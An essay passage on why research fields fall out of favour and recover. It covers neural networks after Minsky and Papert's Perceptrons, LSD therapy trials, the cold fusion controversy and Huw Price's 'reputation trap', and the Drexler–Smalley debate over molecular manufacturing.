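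An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and its negative signal is strong enough to cancel them. Specialists knew this by 1961, but they lacked a reliable rule for training networks with several layers of adjustable weights. When such a network gives a wrong answer, the error appears at the output, and it is hard to tell which earlier weights caused it.

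Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had gone to school with Rosenblatt, and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent years working out what perceptrons could not do. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they showed that single-layer machines had severe difficulty telling whether a figure was in one piece. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to networks with more layers would be "sterile". Many AI researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

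### Publicity, limits or rivalry

Rosenblatt's publicity made him enemies. One scientist called him "a press agent's dream", and Yovits remembered people at MIT disparaging everything he did. But Rosenblatt was candid in his technical writing. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons, including how to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, and he called some of them baffling.

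Rosenblatt's rivals also attracted wild publicity, and it seems to have done them little harm. Minsky, Simon and most other leading AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, the rule-based tradition that later produced expert systems. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he denied saying it. The same article described Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Charles Rosen of the Shakey team thought much of the article was rubbish but was glad of the attention, and Olazaran suspects that it helped the team get funding. Exaggeration alone therefore probably doesn't explain the decline of neural networks, since symbolic AI survived it. It may still have hurt Rosenblatt more, because he had no ARPA contracts to protect him.

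Technical failure explains why two of the three main American groups gave up on neural networks. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's team tried repeatedly to train networks with several adjustable layers but never found a general rule for doing so. Around 1965 Widrow turned to antennas that learned to ignore interference, where the same mathematics worked well. Engineers later used his training rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Rosen's group at SRI met the same obstacle while its grant was running out, and left neural networks to work on Shakey around 1966. Both groups had left about three years before *Perceptrons* appeared, although Minsky had been making many of its arguments at conferences since the late 1950s.

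Rosenblatt continued his work but struggled to get funding. The Office of Naval Research made grants of perhaps $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could spend millions. Marvin Denicoff, who managed such grants for the Navy, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the 1969 book because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit. A colleague at Cornell called him a victim of the Mansfield Amendment. Yovits doubted that a bigger grant would have helped much, since the electronics of the time could not support the machine Rosenblatt wanted. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

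Rivalry over funds also played a part. Papert wrote in 1988 that some of the energy behind the book came from hostility and a belief that money and effort were going to waste on neural networks. Minsky said the field's researchers had been seeking money for bigger machines that "didn't seem to be going anywhere".

Olazaran gives more weight to this contest than to the mathematics. He argues that evidence never settles a scientific dispute by itself, and that the symbolic researchers won because they had ARPA, the best computers and the leading laboratories on their side. He is right that a proof about single-layer machines could not justify abandoning multilayer ones. But Widrow and the SRI group had worked on multilayer machines themselves and failed. The most likely explanation is that technical limits drove out the established groups, that rivalry and a dominant funder then kept new ones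 from replacing them, and that publicity mattered far less.

The neglect was also less complete than is usually claimed. According to Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 talk on the history of AI as a brand, AI textbooks dropped the subject, but related work continued under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning.

The recovery began with results. In the mid-1980s the psychologist David Rumelhart and his colleagues developed back-propagation, a practical way to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Cheaper computing made larger experiments possible. A 1985 meeting on neural networks had 60 participants, and the main conference of 1988 had 2,200. At a 1986 meeting in Utah, a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963 without realising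 that he was in the audience.

DARPA returned more cautiously, approving $33 million over 28 months after its study group had proposed a programme of $390 million over eight years. Even so, a subject many had considered finished was respectable again within about three years, without anyone needing to repair Rosenblatt's reputation first.

### Timothy Leary and LSD

Outside computing, people often blame Timothy Leary for ending research on psychedelic drugs. Leary, a psychologist who left Harvard in 1963, became the most famous advocate of LSD and urged young Americans to take it. Legislators and newspapers turned against the drug, and by the mid-1970s American research on LSD as an aid to psychotherapy had stopped.

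The historian Matthew Oram argues in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* (2012) that researchers' difficulty in proving that LSD therapy worked did as much damage as the controversy. In 1962, Congress had amended the drug laws to require companies to prove a drug's efficacy in "adequate and well-controlled" trials before selling it. Regulators preferred double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who has received the drug and who has received a placebo, but most patients can tell within hours whether they have taken LSD.

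The treatment itself made controlled trials harder. Such trials are supposed to separate a drug's effect from everything around it, but in psychedelic therapy for alcoholism the surroundings were part of the treatment. Patients had weeks of psychotherapy before taking a single large dose in a comfortable room, with music and a therapist present throughout. Advocates believed that the drug did nothing useful by itself and that the benefit came from a profound experience, which the preparation made more likely.

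In one large trial, at Mendota State Hospital in Wisconsin, Arnold Ludwig and colleagues randomly assigned 176 alcoholic men to four treatments. Three included LSD, and the fourth was a period of solitary reflection. Patients in all four groups improved, and those given LSD did no better than the others. Critics objected that Ludwig's team had barely tested psychedelic therapy. Patients had one two-hour interview to prepare them, and after a short therapy session they were alone for most of the time the drug was still active.

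Albert Kurland's team at Spring Grove State Hospital in Maryland followed the original method more closely, with about twenty hours of preparation. To preserve the blind, the team gave 117 patients either 450 micrograms of LSD or 50, a dose they could feel but that was too small to produce the full experience. After six months, the researchers rated drinking as "essentially rehabilitated" in 53% of the high-dose patients and 33% of the low-dose patients. After eighteen months, the figures were 54% and 47%, no longer a statistically significant difference. Only 12% of comparable patients had recovered under the hospital's standard treatment, but that figure came from an earlier study, so the comparison could not count as formal proof. Both LSD groups had also received far more psychotherapy than usual.

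A regulator could reasonably have called this promising but unproven, regardless of what Leary had been saying on television. The law also allowed further research. Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, found that the Food and Drug Administration never prohibited LSD research and supported it more than people generally recognise. He also notes that amphetamines caused a similar scandal in the 1960s and fell under the same new drug laws, yet remained in medical use. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because doctors were already prescribing amphetamines, while LSD was still experimental.

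The scandal did drive away the researchers' most important ally, Sandoz, which had supplied LSD for research and withdrew its sponsorship in 1966. Researchers rarely took a drug through the approval process without a company behind them, so LSD was now much less likely to reach the market, however the trials turned out. Some scientists left the field, citing the difficulty of getting grants and supplies. Oram's evidence shows that Leary doesn't deserve all the blame, but it leaves open whether the research would have survived without him.

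### When new results change little

Sandoz's withdrawal exposes a weakness in the results-and-money view. Its defenders treat money as an alternative explanation to reputation, but sponsors sometimes leave because a subject has become embarrassing. In those cases, the field loses money because of its reputation. Reputation also affects which results a field can produce. The Spring Grove team proposed further research on how to make the six-month benefit last, and a field with sponsors and a good reputation would probably have had the chance to do it.

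Neural network research had a milder form of the problem. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled that Minsky and Papert met his early discoveries with indifference and hostility. In Europe, where more of the work belonged to psychology and neurobiology, research remained relatively strong through the 1970s. European and American researchers used similar methods and could read the same papers, so technical limits alone cannot explain the difference. Results eventually brought American AI researchers back to neural networks, but only after a long period in which few of them paid attention to them.

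The view is weakest at explaining subjects such as cold fusion, which most physicists have avoided since 1989 even though its supporters have kept reporting new results. Those results may well be mistaken, but a scientist who won't examine them for fear of what colleagues will think can't find out. Neither a lack of results nor a lack of money explains that fear.

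## The view that stigma does the damage, and cold fusion

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher of science Huw Price (2022) argues that fear for their reputations has kept scientists from giving cold fusion a fair hearing since 1989. Price expects the field to prove at least partly right, so he is not a neutral observer. He later wrote a history of the field with two of its researchers, *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), which the three openly call partial.

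### Utah, 1989

Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton was one of the world's leading electrochemists. He and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. The current drove deuterium into an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. Fleischmann and Pons reported more heat than any chemical reaction could have produced, along with neutrons and tritium, two products of nuclear fusion. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal at close to room temperature. If they were right, the world would have a cheap and almost unlimited source of clean energy.

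They announced this at a press conference on 23 March 1989, before other scientists had seen a paper. They feared that Steven Jones of nearby Brigham Young University would publish first, and their own university encouraged the announcement. Fleischmann had asked a family friend, the journalist Clive Cookson, for advice, and Cookson had told him not to do it.

The short paper that Fleischmann and Pons published in April gave few details of how they had prepared the palladium or calibrated their instruments. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment anyway, partly by guesswork. A few reported heat or neutrons, but most found nothing. The Department of Energy (1989) reported in a June summary of work at government laboratories that Sandia National Laboratories had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days without detecting heat, tritium or neutrons. Sandia recorded "unexpected" false neutron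 signals in its other experiments, so a less careful laboratory could easily have announced a confirmation.

On 1 May, scientists from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. One of them, Nathan Lewis, argued that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the temperature readings, that the palladium might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few control experiments. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides, thought this session had put cold fusion outside mainstream science five weeks after the press conference.

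Messinger and his co-authors think the rejection took longer. In October, the National Science Foundation and an electricity industry institute held a workshop in Washington for sceptics and believers. Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, told them that the research should continue as pure science and that talk of practical uses was premature.

Meanwhile the Energy Secretary had asked for an official review. A panel of 25 members spent six months on it, according to Greco (2021) in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*. The final report, *Cold Fusion Research* (Energy Research Advisory Board, 1989), went to him in November. The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would yield useful energy. It opposed any special funding or research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through ordinary grants.

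The panel's co-chair Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize in physics, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble admitting that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims were true or false. He explained that the dispute was hard to settle because even the strongest proponents said the experiment worked only some of the time, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as one of those they expected.

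The journal *Nature* was much harsher. Its editor, John Maddox, published a farewell to cold fusion in March 1990, and in the same issue his colleague David Lindley wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended it sooner. Maddox had his own reasons to be strict. Critics had attacked him in 1988 for publishing results that seemed to support homeopathy, and he worried that the Utah affair would lower the public's opinion of science. In Gieryn's terms, this was boundary-work to protect the scientists inside the boundary, much like the Edinburgh anatomists' exclusion of George Combe.

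### Why most physicists thought the claim was wrong

Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another strongly at short distances. Reactors overcome this repulsion with extreme heat. ITER, the large international fusion reactor in France, will need about 150 million degrees Celsius (Greshko, 2019, *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*). A battery connected to a jar of heavy water produces nothing close to that temperature, and physicists knew of no way for a palladium crystal to overcome the repulsion without it.

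The missing radiation was an even bigger problem. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they normally produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, about equally often. Greco's figures put the energy released at 3.27 and 4.03 million electronvolts, an average of 3.65 million, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a cell that made one watt of heat in this way would need about 1.7 trillion fusions every second. About half would release a neutron:

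1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ÷ 2 ≈ 860 billion neutrons per second

That would be a dangerous amount of radiation for anyone working beside the cell, and nobody measured anything close to it. In a third, much rarer reaction, the nuclei form helium-4 and emit a powerful gamma ray, but the gamma rays were missing too. Fleischmann and Pons did publish a gamma-ray spectrum, but even Messinger and his co-authors call it a blunder. Anyone who believed in the heat therefore had to believe that the nuclei had overcome their repulsion and then released their energy without the usual radiation. The Energy Department's panel concluded that this would require "an entirely new nuclear process".

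Physicists sometimes discover new processes, so the argument from theory was strong but not final. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern quantum theory, thought the crystal might make such a process possible and spent part of his last years looking for it. Only very good measurements could have outweighed the theory, and the experiments did not produce them. The Christian Science Monitor's *REVIEW PANEL FINDS NO PROOF OF COLD FUSION* reports that four outside scientists who reviewed the Utah experiments found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it.

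Messinger and his co-authors object that the failed replications proved less than people thought, because nobody outside Utah had the full experimental procedure. Fleischmann and Pons also said that only 10–20% of their electrodes gave excess heat, while a well-known failed replication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a single electrode. If their claim was true, a one-electrode test would have missed the effect 80–90% of the time. A laboratory would have needed between 14 and 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing it.

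The same arithmetic counts against Fleischmann and Pons when many laboratories fail. If fifty laboratories each tested one electrode with a 10% chance of working, the chance that all fifty would fail is about 0.5%. Defenders can answer that the other laboratories had the wrong palladium or too little deuterium in it, so their chance of success was close to zero. That may be true, but as Ramsey pointed out, defenders could explain away any number of failures this way.

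Decades of further work did not resolve the difficulty. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) summarizes about eight years of American military research on cold fusion, which many in the field now prefer to call low energy nuclear reactions, or LENR. The navy's scientists measured more heat than chemistry could explain in fewer than 6% of attempts, and they never found out what triggered it. Either a real but delicate effect or an occasional measurement fault could produce these results.

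### The reputation trap

Price accepts that scientists had good reason to doubt Fleischmann and Pons in 1989. But he argues that a failure to replicate is always provisional, so good new results should reopen the question. He objects that they could not, because cold fusion had fallen into what he calls a reputation trap.

The trap begins when early failures give the subject a bad name. A scientist who merely looks at the evidence with an open mind then starts to seem unsound too. Good scientists stay away to protect their reputations, which leaves the work to people who have already lost theirs. When these people report positive results, others ignore them because of who they are and what they study. The lack of support from respected scientists then looks like further proof that the subject is worthless. Price complains that this reasoning is circular, because scientists dismiss new experiments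 on the grounds that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they believe it is pseudoscience because the old experiments failed.

Goodstein watched this happen in Rome in December 1993, when his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, a respected Italian physicist, spoke to the university's physicists. Scaramuzzi reported that new experiments had answered each of Lewis's criticisms. He also offered a possible explanation for the erratic results. Heat apparently never occurred with fewer than about 0.85 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, and almost always occurred above that level. Another laboratory could have tested this. The professors listened politely and, as far as Goodstein could tell, were mainly sad that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

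In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri, to examine a laboratory in Israel, and he said on air that its excess heat seemed real. A prominent professor then telephoned him in anger, refused to go through the data with him and called people like him charlatans. Reviewers for the American Physical Society's journal treated Schwinger's paper with contempt despite his Nobel Prize, and he resigned from the society over it.

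These stories come mostly from people who took cold fusion seriously, and rejected authors in every field complain about reviewers. But Goodstein was not a believer, and he thought isolation was also making the research worse. Cold fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, so they missed the criticism that other scientists' work receives. Researchers in the field accepted one another's results at face value because they did not want to help their enemies. Cranks flourished as a result, which gave outsiders a better reason to stay away.

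Outsiders were not solely to blame for this damage, however. Michael McKubre, who led the field's best-known American laboratory for many years, blamed his colleagues and himself for hiding results in the hope of money and fame. Fleischmann and Pons also made the field easier to mock by taking an incomplete experiment to the press. Their rival, Jones, offers a partial comparison. He claimed only a few neutrons and no useful heat, and *Nature* published his paper, yet his line of work also became disreputable, perhaps because outsiders no longer distinguished his claim from theirs.

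Price makes four recommendations, which he also means to apply to warnings about extreme risks from AI and other technologies. He wants scientists to treat it as common sense that the evidence needed to dismiss a claim depends on how much harm would result from dismissing it wrongly. He takes this idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas and sums it up as "High stakes/low bar". He also wants scientists to understand how reputation traps work, so that they can question their own reactions. He would discourage words such as "crank" and "crackpot", which insult a person without identifying an error. Finally, he asks for humility from people who are sure of their opinion but know less about the evidence than those they dismiss.

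### How low should the bar be?

Suppose that an inquiry costs $10 million and that success would be worth $10 billion. The inquiry pays, on average, if the chance of success multiplied by $10 billion is greater than $10 million. The chance must therefore be greater than:

$10 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.001, or 0.1%

A sceptic who is 99% sure that nothing will come of the inquiry should still pay for it, since a 1% chance of $10 billion is worth $100 million. But the inquiry succeeds only if it leads to something useful, which takes more than the effect being real. If cold fusion had a 5% chance of being real, and a $10 million inquiry had a 2% chance of turning a real effect into a technology, the overall chance would be 0.1% and the inquiry would only break even. Price suggests that any subject like this with a 5% chance of being real deserves serious attention, a threshold he considers generous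 to his critics.

But thousands of other fringe claims could meet the same standard. If 5,000 inventors each promised something worth $10 billion, testing them all would cost $50 billion. With an average chance of 0.2%, about ten would succeed, and the tests would return $100 billion. With an average chance of 0.01%, the expected return would be $5 billion, a tenth of the cost. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.2% from one of 0.01% by reading a proposal.

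The rule also gives inventors a reason to exaggerate. Someone who promises $10 trillion instead of $10 billion lowers the bar from one in a thousand to one in a million without offering any new evidence. A funder who applied the rule mechanically would reward the kind of overreach that got cold fusion into trouble.

Price has a partial answer, since his 5% threshold would exclude most fringe claims. He thinks cold fusion clears it because trained scientists at established laboratories have reported unexplained heat for decades. That does distinguish it from a claim backed only by its inventor. But a funder with a fixed budget must also compare cold fusion with everything else the money could buy, and a subject can clear a low threshold without being among the best uses of the money. The arithmetic is a better case for a cheap, well-designed first test than for a research programme.

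### Later tests

The Energy Department looked at the subject again in 2004, at the request of researchers in the field. Eighteen reviewers from several disciplines read a survey written by leading proponents, and nine of them also met the proponents for a day. The Department of Energy (2004) reported that about two-thirds of those who judged the evidence for nuclear reactions did not find it conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were "somewhat convinced". Many criticised the design and documentation of the experiments. The reviewers agreed almost unanimously that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, but some LENR researchers complain that money remained as scarce as before.

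Price points out that one convinced reviewer in eighteen is more than 5%, but the share of experts who believe something is not the probability that it is true, and the other seventeen reviewers had read the same survey. The review is better evidence against the trap's strongest defenders, because it shows that a mostly sceptical panel could examine cold fusion without treating it as a joke.

Google paid for the most thorough outside test. Matt Trevithick, a programme manager at the company, had been bothered for years by how quickly scientists had decided the matter. From 2015 he spent $10 million on a team of about thirty researchers at several North American universities and laboratories. The researchers agreed at the start to publish everything, including failures, but worked in secret until *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) described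 the results in *Nature*.

One group tried to pack palladium with deuterium because believers in cold fusion held that heat appeared above a ratio of 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The metal normally absorbs about 0.7 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. The group passed the threshold only twice in several dozen tests, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). The group also found errors in the usual method of measuring the ratio, which relies on electrical resistance, and instead used X-rays to measure how far the metal had swollen.

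Another group built four extremely precise calorimeters to measure heat, and found no evidence of excess heat in 420 samples of nickel powder heated in hydrogen. Physicists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory repeated a 1990s experiment in which electrified palladium in a cloud of charged deuterium had apparently made extra tritium. They saw no extra tritium. Fusion was extremely rare, but it happened 100 to 160 times more often than they had expected at such low energies.

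The nickel result is strong evidence against claims that hot nickel powder readily produces heat. The palladium result is much weaker evidence, because the team seldom reached the conditions that believers consider necessary. Berlinguette and his co-authors similarly wrote that scepticism was justified but that nobody had yet ruled cold fusion out. The Oxford physicist Frank Close objected in Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m* that you cannot prove a negative, and said he would withdraw his money from anyone who invested it in such work.

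Google's money changed the field's reputation more than it changed the evidence. In 2020 the European Union gave two LENR projects a total of nearly €10 million, and the official description of one cited Google's research. In the United States, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, ARPA-E, held a workshop in 2021 and then put about $10 million into eight projects. ARPA-E said researchers were stuck because they needed firm evidence to get money and money to get firm evidence. To solve this, the agency wanted one "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could repeat. It favoured measuring neutrons and other radiation over heat, because heat is easy to mismeasure and does not by itself indicate a nuclear reaction.

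Messinger and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that early reports from the programme were encouraging, though two of these researchers belong to one of its teams. The group still described an irrefutable reference experiment as something the field might achieve in future.

Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia continued without Google and published another paper in *Nature* in August 2025. Its bench-top machine, the Thunderbird Reactor, fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target. Some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal, and detectors count the neutrons this releases. The neutron count rose as deuterium built up in the target and then levelled off. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium in from the other side, the count rose by a further 15% on average. One volt packed in as much deuterium as 800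 atmospheres of pressure would, according to the university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025).

The paper shows that electrochemistry can increase the rate of a fusion reaction that a beam of fast ions has already started. Physicists have produced fusion by firing deuterium at deuterium since 1934, so the beam's role is well understood. The experiment does not show that fusion occurs in palladium without a beam, which is what Fleischmann and Pons claimed. The team didn't measure heat, and the machine produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it used, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025). In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette presents the machine as a research tool and not a source of energy.

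### Price's critics and his bets

Price first published his argument in the magazine *Aeon* in 2015, and the biologist Jerry Coyne replied on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). Coyne thought scientists had tested cold fusion fairly, and that the repeated failures and missing gamma rays were reason enough to drop it. He added that there are vast numbers of cranks for every neglected Galileo. He also described an "anti-reputation trap", because whoever confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize.

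The prize is an incentive, but it rewards only success. A young physicist who thinks cold fusion has a 1% chance of working faces a 99% chance of spending several years on it and getting only a damaged reputation. The world might gain billions from the attempt, but the physicist would bear most of the risk. That is why it took a rich company and established professors to investigate it again. But their results were closer to what Coyne would have predicted than to what Price hoped for.

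Coyne's strongest criticism concerned Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said that his device, the E-Cat, produced commercially useful heat. Price had become interested in cold fusion through Rossi in 2011, and in his 2015 essay he reported several pieces of good news about him, including two favourable tests by Swedish and Italian physicists. Price wrote that fraud or error was possible but seemed less and less likely. Coyne, drawing on the physicist Ethan Siegel, pointed out that Rossi himself had helped to load, start and stop the device and remove the powder for analysis in the test where the physicists reported changes in the fuel. Several of the testers had also worked with him before.

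Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, later refused to pay him an $89 million fee for a year-long trial. He sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. By 2019 Price accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with the company. The affair also undermines Price's claim that a false positive does little harm. That may be true of a small academic study, but investors and honest researchers can lose a great deal when people give a bad claim the benefit of the doubt.

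Several of Price's critics had bet against him at long odds. He would win if, after three years, either Rossi or the company Brillouin Energy had produced evidence that its device more likely than not worked. In March 2019 he gave up on Rossi but still thought Brillouin very probably had what it claimed. In mid-2019 three judges, all physicists, ruled against him on both.

Losing those bets doesn't refute the low bar, since a claim's probability can be below 50% and still above 5%. Price says the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that cold fusion deserved attention. But the rule depends on someone estimating the odds, and Price's own estimates have been too high. In 2022 he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet, which was then expected to have an industrial boiler on sale in 2023. In their 2026 history, he and his co-authors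 acknowledge that neither Clean Planet nor anyone else has released a working prototype reactor.

### Who else lost

Outside cold fusion, the field most likely to have suffered from the stigma is the study of metals loaded with hydrogen. Engineers need to know how hydrogen enters and leaves palladium for energy storage, chemical manufacturing and gas sensors, whether or not Fleischmann and Pons were right. Google's researchers told Greshko that much basic work of this kind had probably gone undone because of its association with cold fusion. Their own output gives this claim some support. By May 2019 they had produced ten peer-reviewed publications and three preprints without finding any cold fusion, and one line of this work led to a reactor for adding hydrogen to other chemicals. But $10 million would produce papers in most fields, so this doesn't prove that stigma had caused the gap.

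The stigma may also have held back nuclear physics. The Berkeley team found its unexpectedly high fusion rate in a kind of low-energy experiment that few laboratories had been doing. Berlinguette believes his 2020 federal grant was the first Canadian government money for LENR in thirty years. Scientists who do such work are still careful about what they call it. In 2020, NASA researchers reported fusion inside a deuterium-loaded metal. One of them, long active in the cold fusion community, insisted that it was hot fusion.

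Conventional fusion research seems to have escaped the stigma, though it shares a name and a goal with the Utah claim. Governments later committed about €20 billion to ITER, and physicists who had tested cold fusion in 1989 could return to their old work. One of them, Hans-Stephan Bosch of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, found nothing, published his result and later became head of Wendelstein 7-X, a large German fusion experiment. Testing the claim when many others were doing so did his career no visible harm, but researchers who were still testing it several years later were stigmatized.

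## Nanotechnology after the Drexler–Smalley dispute

Unlike cold fusion, which lost its standing after laboratories around the world failed to repeat an experiment, molecular manufacturing had no experiment to repeat. Its founder, Eric Drexler, had calculations and a widely read book. Many chemists and physicists went on to use his term, "nanotechnology", for quite different work. When the American government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the 2000s, it funded those scientists and gave almost nothing to Drexler's proposal.

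### One proposal in two books

A chemist normally mixes molecules in a liquid and lets random motion bring them together. Which atoms join depends on how reactive each part of each molecule is. Drexler proposed that a nanoscale machine could instead hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen place on a half-built object and press it into contact, so that it bonded only there. He called this mechanosynthesis. In one of his designs for adding carbon, the tool holds a small carbon group by a double bond and pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one part of its own double bond to the group, and pulls away to break the other.

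One such machine would be useless by itself. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Drexler expected his machines to perform around a million steps a second, so a machine that added one atom at each step would need:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 1.6 trillion years

But if the machine could first build a copy of itself, and the copies kept copying, fifty doublings would produce about 10¹⁵ machines, which together could assemble the kilogram in about half a day. Self-replication was therefore important to the proposal, but it also frightened people, because machines that kept doubling would go on building past a kilogram.

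Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for general readers. He complained that existing technology handled atoms "in unruly herds" and said the greatest technological breakthrough in history was still to come. His "assemblers" would build almost anything without pollution, open up the solar system, and give people something close to immortality. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction," he also warned that self-replicating assemblers, like thinking machines, could endanger humanity and all other life.

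*Nanosystems* (1992) grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, and EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* describes the book as a graduate-level survey. It covers the physics of desktop factories in which conveyors carry molecular parts between fixed machines, and how such factories would cope with errors and broken components. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson found Drexler "admirably careful and expert" on the engineering but much weaker outside it.

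*Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems* also describe different machines, and an objection to a free-roaming assembler may not apply to a stationary desktop factory. Drexler told the funder Open Philanthropy (2015) that people need to distinguish between the proposals in each book and those of other advocates. Few readers made these distinctions. In 1999, for example, MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* described both books as depicting self-replicating robots that build things one atom at a time.

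### Bill Joy's essay and the federal budget

In 2000 the United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate research across federal agencies. That April Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics more dangerous than earlier technologies, and that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Two years later Michael Crichton reached a mass audience with *Prey*, a novel about nanotechnology out of control.

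This worried Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He had campaigned for a national research programme for about ten years and believed that talk of the dangers threatened public support for it. Although he became Drexler's opponent, he had credited *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991, with starting his own work in nanotechnology.

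Someone raising money for nanotechnology could have answered Joy by saying that self-replicating machines were possible but controllable, but that would have kept catastrophe a topic at budget hearings. Smalley instead said that they were impossible, a claim that was more reassuring but much harder to prove.

### Fingers

*Scientific American* published articles by both men in September 2001. Smalley imagined an assembler that picked up atoms with tiny mechanical fingers. He argued that the machine would need many fingers to control a reaction, because it would have to control the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was placing. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit into the space where the reaction happened (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also bond to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

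Drexler had described his proposal in the same issue, in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001), and in 2003 he wrote Smalley an open letter. The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters on 1 December in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler called the fingers argument a straw man. He proposed to position reactive molecules, not individual atoms, and said that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, did not need fingers. A ribosome, which makes proteins in cells, joins the right molecules in the right order without gripping individual atoms.

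Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that fingers could not work. He then argued that molecules made the problem worse, because each one contains several atoms that might move out of place, so the machine would need even more fingers. Drexler answered that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. This refutes the objection in its original form, because in every ordinary chemical reaction whole molecules meet without anything gripping their atoms.

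### Water

Smalley next took the comparison with enzymes literally. A machine that worked like an enzyme would need water, he argued, and something would have to supply the enzymes, select the right one for each step and replace it when it was damaged. A machine that worked in water also couldn't build anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone, Smalley pointed out, but not steel, silicon crystals or lasers. He said that enzyme-like chemistry without water had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it if that was what he had in mind.

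Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site would do some of what a solvent does. He noted that chemists already made products such as metals, semiconductors and diamond by reactions in solution or by chemical vapour deposition, which builds up a solid from gases. Selecting parts and catching errors were problems that systems engineers would solve with computers and spare components.

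These examples refute the idea that machines of this kind could make only the materials of living things. But vapour deposition makes diamond in bulk without putting each molecule in a chosen place, and enzymes are precise but work on a limited range of materials. Drexler needed a process with the range of vapour deposition and the precision of enzymes, and he had no working example of one.

### The wrong reaction

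Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. As two molecules react, their atoms have to move together through a particular sequence of positions, which chemists call the reaction coordinate. Two ten-atom molecules have 60 position coordinates, three for each atom, whereas a robot arm that moves and turns one rigid object controls six. Smalley accepted that pushing the molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. An enzyme produces the right one by surrounding the molecules with a large, intricate arrangement of atoms that guides them. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably without such help to be "very, very short".

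Drexler had already suggested that if one set of conditions produced the wrong product, the designer should change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose a different product. He believed that with well-chosen reactants the steps would be as reliable as switching in a computer, and he cited the analysis in *Nanosystems*. But he named no set of reactions that anyone had tested, so the letters left open how many reactions would work.

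The error rate matters a great deal because errors add up. Suppose a component takes a million steps to build. If one step in 10,000 goes wrong, the average component will contain 100 mistakes, but at one in a billion, 999 components in 1,000 will contain none. Spare parts would let a factory tolerate some faults, but probably not a hundred in every component. Nobody had measured how reliable mechanosynthesis would be, so neither man could settle the question by argument.

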